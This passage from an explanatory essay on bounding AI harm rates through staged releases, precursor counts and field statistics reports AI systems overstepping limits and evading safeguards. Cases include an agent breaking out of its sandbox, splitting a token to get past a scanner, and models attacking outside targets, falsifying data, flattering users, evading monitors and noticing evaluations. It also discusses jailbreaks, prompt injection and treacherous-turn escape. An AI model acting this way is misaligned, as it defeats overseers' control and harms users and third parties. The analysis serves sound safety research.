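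The company should not count simulated runs as exposure to hazards missing from the simulator, however many runs it completes. Burton makes a similar point about conditions that nobody has identified, and concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. For the booking agent, the missing hazards might include a change in the ticketing system, a surge of requests during a storm, or customers who approve a wrong cancellation because the agent describes it persuasively. The company can add some of these to the simulator. Until it does, it needs real exposure to them or a safeguard that doesn't depend on simulator evidence, such as sending rebookings to human agents during a storm.

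## Counting precursors when the harm itself is too rare

Real tasks include hazards that a simulator leaves out, but serious harms are so rare that a stage may end without one. The travel company can learn more from the same tasks by counting precursors, which are more frequent events that can lead to the harm. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a flight that the customer wants to keep, and the customer refuses, the attempt is a precursor of a lost trip.

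The method splits the rate of harm into two factors:

rate of harm = rate of the precursor × chance that a precursor escalates into harm.

The company measures the precursor rate in the field and estimates the chance of escalation separately. The FAA's model for twin-engine aircraft used the shutdown of one engine in the same way, as the precursor to losing both.

### A precursor of lost trips

Suppose the agent attempted 55 wrong cancellations in its first 110,000 tasks, and the customer refused every one at the confirmation screen. The precursor rate is 50 per 100,000 tasks. Since none of the 55 escalated, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance of escalation at 3/55. Multiplying the two gives

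55/110,000 × 3/55 = 3/110,000,

which is the bound the company already had from counting lost trips. Precursors therefore improve the bound only if the company has other evidence about escalation.

The company could get this evidence from a trial in which volunteers use a test copy of the app. The app shows them 600 wrong cancellations, and they approve three. The company assumes that every approved cancellation would make a customer lose the trip.

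| | Best estimate | Upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted wrong cancellations | 50 per 100,000 tasks | 65 per 100,000 tasks |
| Chance that the customer approves one | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Lost trips | 0.25 per 100,000 tasks | 0.95 per 100,000 tasks |

Each of the two bounds fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. Their product is just within the company's limit of one per 100,000, after 110,000 tasks instead of 300,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the trial. If the proportions stayed the same, four times as many trial cases would lower the product to 0.57 per 100,000, while four times as many real tasks would lower it only to 0.83.

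The bound holds only if volunteers approve wrong cancellations as often as real customers do. If volunteers read more carefully because they expect a trick, and customers approve wrong cancellations twice as often, the bound rises to 1.9. The bound also covers only trips lost to wrong cancellations. Trips lost because a customer was rebooked onto a flight that leaves too early need a separate precursor.

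The chance that a precursor escalates is very hard to estimate when the precursor is too remote from the harm. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) splits a self-driving car's accident rate into the rate of road hazards, such as a car braking ahead, and the chance that the car fails to respond. The hazard rate comes from recordings of human driving. Between intersections, drivers had to brake at speed about 170 times for every hour they spent driving fast without braking. To stay below one accident per 100,000 hours, which the paper gives as the average for German drivers, a self-driving car could let no more than about one in 17 million of these events become an accident.

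### Near misses at nuclear plants

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its accident sequence precursor programme since 1979 to find events that could have led to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats. A review group had recommended such analyses in 1978. Coyne (2024) reports in *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* that one motive was doubt about whether the main study of reactor risk had listed every way an accident could unfold.

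Plant operators report faults and errors to the NRC. Analysts enter each serious event into a model of that plant and calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the usual threshold for a precursor at 1 in 1,000,000. An event is an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000.

In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the Davis-Besse event a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. It lists seven other significant precursors from 1977, four of them with higher probabilities, so a ranking by probability would not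 have put the stuck valve first.

The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of accidents. For the significant precursors from 1973 to 1979, the sum is about 0.96, and one accident happened, at Three Mile Island. This is only a weak check on the models, because a single accident is compatible with any expected number from about 0.05 to 4.7, and because the analysts made their calculations after the accident. Nearly three quarters of the sum comes from a cable fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, with a probability of 0.4, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978, with a probability of 0.3.

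For 1980 to 2024, the sum for significant precursors is about 0.06, and the most recent one occurred in 2002. If the models are roughly right, the fall is strong evidence of improvement. The count of accidents alone, one in the first period and none in the second, would have been much weaker evidence.

Counting precursors without weighting them by risk can mislead. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside electrical power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of the two contributed about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. The NRC takes the absence of a rising trend as a sign that plants are managing risk effectively. But if four of the 74 had been that serious instead of two, the count would have been the same and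 the total risk more than 60% higher.

### From near-collisions to crashes

Traffic researchers use data on near misses to estimate how often they become crashes. They count conflicts, in which two road users would collide if neither changed course, and record the shortest time to impact in each one. A crash is a conflict in which that time reaches zero. If many conflicts come within 1.5 seconds of impact, fewer within one second and very few within half a second, researchers can extend the pattern to zero to estimate how often crashes occur.

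Extreme-value theory supplies the curve. Researchers choose a threshold of s seconds and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values beyond a threshold, to the conflicts that come closer than that. The distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. The share of those conflicts that end in a crash is

(1 + ξs/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Suppose cameras record 400 conflicts within 1.5 seconds at an intersection in 100 hours. If ξ is −0.2 and σ is 0.35, the share of conflicts that become crashes is (1/7)⁵, or about one in 16,800, which gives a forecast of 2.1 crashes a year. If σ is 0.40, the share is (1/4)⁵ and the forecast is 34 crashes a year. If σ is 0.30, the share is zero, so crashes are impossible under the formula. A small error in the fitted curve can therefore change the forecast greatly.

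The method has nevertheless produced sensible forecasts. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used near-collisions from 250,000 kilometres of driving to estimate the rate of rear-end crashes, and found the result reasonable compared with crash statistics. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, got better results by measuring how close a car came to the point where it could no longer avoid a collision, rather than how close it came to the collision itself.

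Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, applied the method to simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds, England. With simulated drivers that had learned from real traffic, the forecasts fell within the 95% interval for the actual crash rate at all five intersections. But these intervals were wide. At one intersection, which had three crashes in three years, any forecast from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year counted as correct. When the team pooled its five simulation runs, only three of the five forecasts fell within the interval. The paper's formula for yearly crashes also leaves out the number of conflicts, which the calculation would normally include, so some of the agreement may be luck.

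Counting the crashes in the simulation was far worse, predicting 47,304 crashes a year at an intersection that had fewer than three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulated drivers' training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes.

Near misses can't be used to predict crashes that happen without them. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that a risky situation that never becomes a conflict is left out of the extreme-value calculation. This could matter more for self-driving cars than for human drivers, because a distracted driver often brakes late and produces a near miss, while software that fails to recognise an obstacle may not brake at all.

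### Do minor and severe events share causes?

A falling precursor count is evidence of falling risk only if the precursor and the harm have the same causes. In 1931, H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion. The safety consultant Fred Manuele, in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), objected that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's records have not survived, and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones.

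Traffic data are mixed on whether minor events rise and fall with severe ones. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, an early study from Purdue University, found a significant relationship between crashes and how often one vehicle narrowly missed another. But *Lytx report shows crash severity easing, but minor collisions on the rise*, which uses data from a company that sells video monitoring to vehicle fleets, found that minor collisions rose 5% in 2025, while severe crashes per mile fell 4% and moderately severe ones fell 41%. A manager who tracked only minor collisions would have concluded that the roads were getting more dangerous, though one year of a vendor's data cannot settle the question.

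BP relied on minor injury rates to judge safety at its Texas City refinery and missed a much larger danger. On 23 March 2005, workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The rate of minor injuries such as falls and cut hands has little to do with whether a tower is overfilled. In 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

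The refinery did have relevant precursors. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found eight earlier serious incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. A useful precursor has some of the same causes as the harm, even if it injures nobody. For the booking agent, a refused cancellation is probably a much better precursor of a lost trip than a misspelt name is.

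### Safeguards that fail together

An event may have to pass several safeguards before it causes harm. Suppose a wrong cancellation must get past a fixed rule, a second AI model and the customer, and each misses one in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss one in a million. But if 5% of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, they all miss about 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times as many. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that rate.

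The NRC's list includes several such common-cause failures. At Turkey Point in Florida in 1973, all three backup pumps failed to start automatically because nobody had installed the fuses in their starting circuits. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads from the water treatment system clogged the strainers of every backup pump. At Salem in New Jersey in 1983, the same mechanical fault caused both of the reactor's automatic shutdown breakers to stick. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, but the breakers failed again within days.

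The booking agent's safeguards could all fail on the same error. If the agent misreads a fare rule, a second model from the same supplier may misread it too, and the customer may believe the explanation on the confirmation screen. The company should therefore test the whole chain at once, using wrong cancellations that the agent attempted, because invented ones might be easier to spot. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in 2,000 get through, it would need about 6,000 tests without a failure.

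### Precursors for AI agents

The table gives three events that the operator of an AI agent could count.

| Precursor | Example for the booking agent | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | The agent tries to delete a backup and lacks permission | A stricter block raises the count without any change in the agent |
| Action outside the assigned scope | The agent opens another customer's booking but changes nothing | The company sees only the actions it logs |
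| Correction by a user | The customer refuses or reverses a cancellation | Customers who trust the agent more may check less |

The calculation is especially unreliable when customers stop checking, because corrections then fall while the chance of escalation rises. The count also loses its value if the company trains the agent to avoid blocked actions, because a lower count could mean either that the agent has stopped attempting the harmful act or that it has found a way to do it that the block doesn't cover.

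To find out whether a precursor predicts serious harm, the company can start with less severe but more common harms, such as a trip the customer saved at small cost. Staff check whether each one began with the precursor. If all of the first ten did, up to 26% of such harms could still begin some other way, at 95% confidence. If the same were true of lost trips, the earlier bound of 0.95 per 100,000 would rise to about 1.3, and the agent would no longer meet the limit.

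The company can also use the precursor count to forecast these less severe harms before each stage, then compare the forecast with the result. The forecasts should be accurate across versions of the agent and groups of customers. If engineers remove a cause of the precursor, the harms should become less frequent too. If only the precursor count falls, the two probably have different causes, or the repair has only kept the precursor from being counted.

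The company can use precursors to halt the agent before these checks are complete, since a mistaken halt is reversible. At 50 attempted wrong cancellations per 100,000 tasks, detecting that an update had doubled the rate would take about 47,000 tasks on each version, compared with 2.35 million for serious harms. Åsljung, in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposes a similar monitor for self-driving cars, based on near-collisions. In a hypothetical development project, the monitor greatly reduced the public's exposure to an unsafe release, compared with waiting for actual collisions.

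## Limited releases of AI models

AI developers often give a new model to a small group before releasing it to everyone. Suppose 10,000 people use a new chatbot for four weeks and none comes to serious harm. That is 40,000 user-weeks, so the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 3/40,000, or about 1 in 13,000 user-weeks.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the rate of harm equaled the bound, the model would harm about 90,000 of them every week. A harm that occurs once in a million user-weeks has a 96% chance of never appearing in the beta, but at full scale it would affect about 1,200 people a week.

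Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million user-weeks takes 3 million user-weeks without a case. The 10,000 testers would need almost six years to reach that total, but 750,000 users, or 0.06% of OpenAI's weekly users, could do it in four weeks. A company of this size can easily collect the exposure, but finding out whether anyone was harmed is much harder.

If the harm depends mainly on who the user is, such as whether they are prone to delusions, four weeks of use by one person provide little more evidence than one week, and the bound is closer to 3/10,000, or 1 in 3,300. A harm that takes months to develop would not appear in the beta.

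A beta is better at detecting frequent problems. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about seven of the 10,000 testers. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 34,000 user-weeks on the new model and as many on the old one, according to the formula for canary releases. The beta is just large enough for this if the developer keeps a comparison group, looks for these signs and can treat the user-weeks as independent.

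### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These results and those of most automated tests were good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

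The full rollout took place on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI then monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part in the A/B test, but a larger test would probably only have made OpenAI more confident in the favourable result. The test measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the test relied partly on a measure that the model had been trained to improve.

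None of the tests in the release process tracked this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. The detected share d in the earlier formula for missed harms, 3/(nd), was close to zero, and no amount of exposure gives a useful bound when d is that small. OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy tests and to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers may notice a change in tone before it shows up in rating counts, but they may not use the model as other people do.

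### A long-running agent inside OpenAI

A company can also release a model to its own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During that use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions say to post results on the website GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and submitted the results to GitHub. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access token. The model split the token in two, reassembled it while its program was running, and openly stated that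 this was to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

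One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before running. Calling this low severity seems generous, because a time-out prevented the damage rather than a safeguard. It would deserve more weight in a count of precursors.

OpenAI restored limited access after these tests. On 20 July 2026, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not give the number of users, tasks or hours, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention.

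The missing numbers matter less for the decision to pause, because a few incidents were enough to show that the model would work around a control. The decision to expand again requires knowing how often such incidents occur relative to the total amount of use.

### Mythos Preview and Astra

Some releases are limited because of what users could do with the model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected partners, under Project Glasswing. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports Anthropic's explanation that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

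*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the members include Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* puts the first group at nearly 50 partners and reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more. According to the vendor blog WaveSpeedAI, Anthropic said at the start that it did not plan to make this model generally available but eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class safely at scale.

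The limit on access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool. How long it should last depends on how quickly they make the repairs, and little on how many tasks the partners complete without incident. According to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's safety documentation, automated classifiers monitored the partners for misuse but did not block anything. The partners' use therefore couldn't test the blocking that a public release would rely on.

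OpenAI gave users access to GPT-6 Astra in several steps. The first was a period of restricted use inside the company before more employees could use the model as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on training and testing after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

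OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that some cybersecurity customers were the first to get it, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to let businesses address vulnerabilities. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised access to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days". The released version refuses advanced security work, such as writing a program to demonstrate a flaw. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for such work and planned to widen access in the following weeks.

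OpenAI based this release on tests of the model and its safeguards. It announced the timetable for paying users on the first day, before the first organisations could have built up a record of use. The company could still have halted the rollout if early use had gone badly. But a few days of use by a limited set of organisations can reveal only frequent faults, so this stage was more like a canary release than an exposure gate for serious harm.

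### What a few hundred runs can show

A small sample is enough to detect a common behaviour. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs with safeguards switched off (8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%). At a rate of 8%, a behaviour has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in the first 28 runs.

AISI also tested Astra, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. AISI gave the model difficult security challenges in a simulated environment where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. The intervals for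 the two attack rates, 9% to 15% and 0.05% to 1.4%, do not overlap, so about 1,000 runs were enough to show that clearer instructions made a large difference.

The testers chose the situations that produced the 8% and 12% rates, so neither rate measures how often the behavior would occur in real use. If one real task in 100,000 resembled AISI's security challenge and Astra behaved as it did in the test, the rate would be about 1.2 per million tasks. Production safeguards might stop some of those actions. Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI had not yet established whether this affected Astra's behavior.

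Tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, show how quickly a sample can become too small to detect problems as a model's behaviour improves. In a simulated research task, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. A sample of 100 runs was enough to detect the problem in Sol, but would have had an 84% chance of missing it in Astra. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rate as substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason.

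### Counts from monitoring

The system card includes a much larger test, in which OpenAI used Astra and simulated tools to replay 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. An automated monitor graded Astra's behaviour from 0 to 4. The results are closer to field data than AISI's scenarios but are not a record of live use.

The monitor gave 34 tasks a grade of 3, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. No task received a 4, the grade for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 grade-3 flags on the same tasks.

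The monitor may miss cases, and the card gives no single figure for the share the monitor catches in ordinary work, so the table shows the upper bounds at 95% confidence for several possible shares.

| Share of cases the monitor catches | Grade 3 or above, per 100,000 tasks | Grade 4, per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83 | 5.5 |
| Half | 167 | 11 |
| One in five | 418 | 28 |
| One in ten | 835 | 55 |

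These bounds assume that every flag is genuine, that the tasks are independent, and that Astra behaved as it would have in live use. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original ones, which came from several models. Excluding the 9.6% would raise the bounds by only about a tenth, so the monitor's detection rate matters far more.

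That rate is probably lowest for the behaviour in the last column, because a model following a hidden plan, unlike a careless one, would have a reason to conceal it. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage in secret, and that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than Sol's. If the monitor caught only one such case in 1,000, the bound would be 5.5% of tasks. The count is fairly good evidence that Astra oversteps less often than Sol in OpenAI's own coding work, but only weak evidence about deliberate concealment.

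OpenAI adds that, outside synthetic tests, the monitor has given a 4 only by mistake. Turning that into a bound would require the number of real tasks it has monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has extended this kind of monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, so the number of monitored tasks should grow quickly. But OpenAI warns that the results from its own staff do not directly measure safety outside the company, because customers use the model differently.

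### Why misuse breaks the constant-rate model

For deliberate misuse, the assumption of a constant rate fails because the people who cause the harm may be absent from the early stage.

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone able and willing to use a model for a serious cyberattack. A beta of 10,000 randomly chosen users has a 90% chance of including no such person, and vetting the users raises that chance towards 100%. A release to 1.2 billion users would include about 12,000 such people. A clean record from vetted security researchers largely reflects their honesty, so it is very weak evidence of what the model would do for an attacker.

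Ordinary users usually give up after a refusal, but attackers also learn from refusals, reword the request and try again. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 20,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of getting through, and can then reuse the trick or publish it. The system card describes universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find. The rate of misuse could therefore stay at zero for months and then jump within a day.

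Attackers can still reach a model released only to a vetted group. OpenAI's analysis of possible attacks includes stolen accounts of trusted users, and harmful projects split into innocent-looking steps across several sessions or accounts. Attackers without an account can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. The security company Gray Swan tested this with 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% of the time against Sol.

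The travel company's booking agent has the same weakness. A fraudster has little reason to plant instructions on a hotel's website while the agent serves 500 customers, but may do so once it serves millions. A lack of attacks in the early stages therefore would not show that the agent can resist them.

For misuse, counting attacks by skilled testers makes more sense than counting ordinary user-weeks. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 in 1,000 for attempts of that kind. The bound doesn't cover methods the testers didn't think of, so the developer also needs to be able to detect a successful attack and cut off access quickly. A small first stage still helps, because the developer has fewer accounts to watch while learning how well detection and cutoff work.

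### Expansion without a stated minimum

*Path to Astra* explains the decision to release the model in terms of the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. It sets no minimum number of users, tasks or days that one stage must complete before the next begins. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and the long-running agent don't set a minimum either.

A minimum number of tasks is easy to set for harms that arise in ordinary use, but no count of ordinary use would cover misuse. A developer that has published a minimum may also feel entitled to expand as soon as it reaches it. Suppose a developer would tolerate one grade-4 action per 100,000 tasks and has evidence that its monitor catches half of them. It would then need 600,000 monitored tasks without the monitor catching one, about 11 times as many as OpenAI simulated for Astra. Publishing that requirement before the release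 would let outsiders check whether it had been met, and would oblige the developer to measure what its monitor misses.

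## Whether field experience can bound a one-time catastrophe

If a monitor catches one grade-4 action in 600,000 tasks, the developer can correct the model and restart the count. After some harms, that would be impossible. The travel company might not survive losing its reservation records and its backups. On a far larger scale, an AI model might escape its operators' control and do damage that nobody can stop or repair. No record collected before such an event can include it, which raises the question of whether any such record can usefully bound the risk.

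### Failure rates of one in a billion

The best-known argument that field experience can't bound a one-time catastrophe comes from aircraft software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It argues that this limit isn't extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

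It is difficult to confirm that a system meets the limit. If an observer has no prior knowledge of a system that has run without failure, they can give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. To support a median of a billion hours to the next failure, the system would have to run for a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge helps only if it is very strong. In one example, an observer who wants a median of a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to believe the median is a million hours before the test starts.

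In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long engineers would have to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Removing faults during the test doesn't make it practical, because the remaining faults take longer and longer to appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six faults in one experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

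AI developers accumulate exposure much faster than aircraft makers. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users spent an hour a week with its models, the company would pass 3 billion hours in less than three weeks. But with so much use, the tolerable rate of catastrophe per hour is far lower. If OpenAI would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in a year, then by the rule of three it would need 30,000 years without one, at the same scale, to show that the risk is that low. In general, showing that the chance of catastrophe in the next stage is at most ε takes about 3/ε past stages of the same size without a catastrophe, however many users each stage has.

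Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts about whether the test setup was trustworthy limited the dependability that could be claimed from them. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common reading that they had set a single numerical limit for all software. What an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

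### When a whole stage is one trial

These calculations treat every hour as a separate chance of failure. That may be wrong for an AI model that would seize control if it could. Whether it can depends on its abilities, its permissions and the safeguards around it, and all its copies share these for the whole stage. A million uneventful tasks might then amount to one trial. After n uneventful stages, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per stage is

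1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Uneventful stages | Upper bound per stage (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A forecast is less alarming than the bound but still far from reassuring. Littlewood and Strigini use a uniform prior to forecast whether a development method that has always produced good software will do so again. After five successes, the next product still has a one in seven chance of falling short.

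The travel company can choose the unit by asking what would have had to be different for the catastrophe to happen. If one oddly worded request could make the agent erase the records, each task is a trial. If the agent would erase them only with a permission it hasn't yet received, even a million tasks without that permission include no trials. When the company can't tell which applies, it should use the larger unit.

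### Hazards that grow with scale or capability

In the table, each stage carries the same risk, but developers usually make each stage larger than the last and often more capable. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini acknowledges that the statistical models for self-driving cars assume a stationary world, in which neither the system nor its surroundings change.

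After 100 weeks without a catastrophe among 100 AI agents, the upper bound on the hazard is 3% per week. The bound for 1,000 agents depends on how the hazard grows. If it grows in proportion to the number of agents, the bound is about 30% per week. If a catastrophe requires two agents to combine their access, the hazard could instead grow with the number of pairs, which rises from 4,950 to about 500,000. The bound would then be about three catastrophes a week, which is too high to be useful. If a catastrophe required 500 agents working together, the first 100 weeks would include no exposure to it.

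A model that cannot break out of its sandbox also gains no exposure to the risk of an escape, even after years of service, so a more capable successor starts with zero exposure to that risk. The confidence horizon doesn't help here because it is a multiple of past operation and is valid only if future operation carries the same risk.

Growth can also make a system safer, for example by paying for a larger security team, but the early record contains no information about which effect will be stronger.

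### Systems that behave well until they could succeed

A capable model might behave well only until it expects misbehaving to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Before the turn, such a model would produce the same clean record as a safe one, so the record can't be used to tell them apart.

Suppose reviewers give a new model a 78% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being careless and a 2% chance of being strategic in this sense. A long clean record rules out carelessness but not strategic behavior, so the chance that the model is strategic rises to 2.5% (2/80) and stays there however many more clean tasks follow.

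This result depends on the strategic model never making a mistake. If it revealed itself once in a million tasks on average, 3 million clean tasks would reduce the 2.5% to about 0.13%. An overconfident model might also act before it could succeed. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that is patient and judges its own chances well. Present models often misbehave openly, but that is weak evidence about whether a more capable model would.

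### Losses dominated by the largest event

Even a record with many incidents can mislead if the largest losses are much bigger than the rest. Suppose every incident costs the travel company at least $1,000, and the share of incidents costing more than x dollars is (1,000/x)^1.1. The average cost is then $11,000. The table shows the loss that the company should expect about one incident in its record to exceed, and the share of the average cost that comes from losses above that amount. The last column shows the same share for exponentially distributed losses, whose largest values are much less extreme.

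| Incidents so far | Loss exceeded about once | Share of the average from larger losses | Same share for exponential losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $66,000 | 66% | 6% |
| 1,000 | $534,000 | 53% | 0.8% |
| 1 million | $285 million | 28% | 0.0015% |

After 1,000 incidents, more than half of the expected loss comes from events larger than any the company has probably seen. Its average loss so far will usually be too low, and that average will look stable until a very large loss occurs. Nuclear accidents have followed a similar pattern, with Chernobyl and Fukushima accounting for most of the recorded cost.

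The share depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1.1, it would be 10% after 1,000 incidents. The company can estimate the exponent from its smaller losses, but it can't check whether the same curve holds for losses larger than any it has had. Losing all its records could have causes that play no part in ordinary incidents.

### Records that only survivors can read

If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody can observe it in their own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes history look safer than it was. The paper is mainly about natural dangers, such as volcanoes and asteroids.

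In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. The probability that no eruption happens is then 0.5, and the probability that one happens and humanity survives is 0.05. Among the cases where humanity survives, 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, include an eruption. Survivors who took 9% as the true probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that probability estimates based on the historical record deserve no confidence for events certain to end humanity.

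Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that such events are rare. Survivors should expect the true rate to be higher than the one they observe, but their survival is also evidence against high rates, and over a long record the two effects cancel out. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* gives an example from the Cold War. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction by nuclear war was equally likely to have been 99% or 10%. Having survived, they should lower the probability of the 99% case from 50% to 1.1%.

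Thomas's reply seems right, but it changes little for AI because the record is so short that survival is weak evidence of safety, even when given full credit. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Even four years without a catastrophe, treated as independent trials with equal risk, would leave an upper bound of 53% on the annual probability of one.

### The case for learning from gradual deployment

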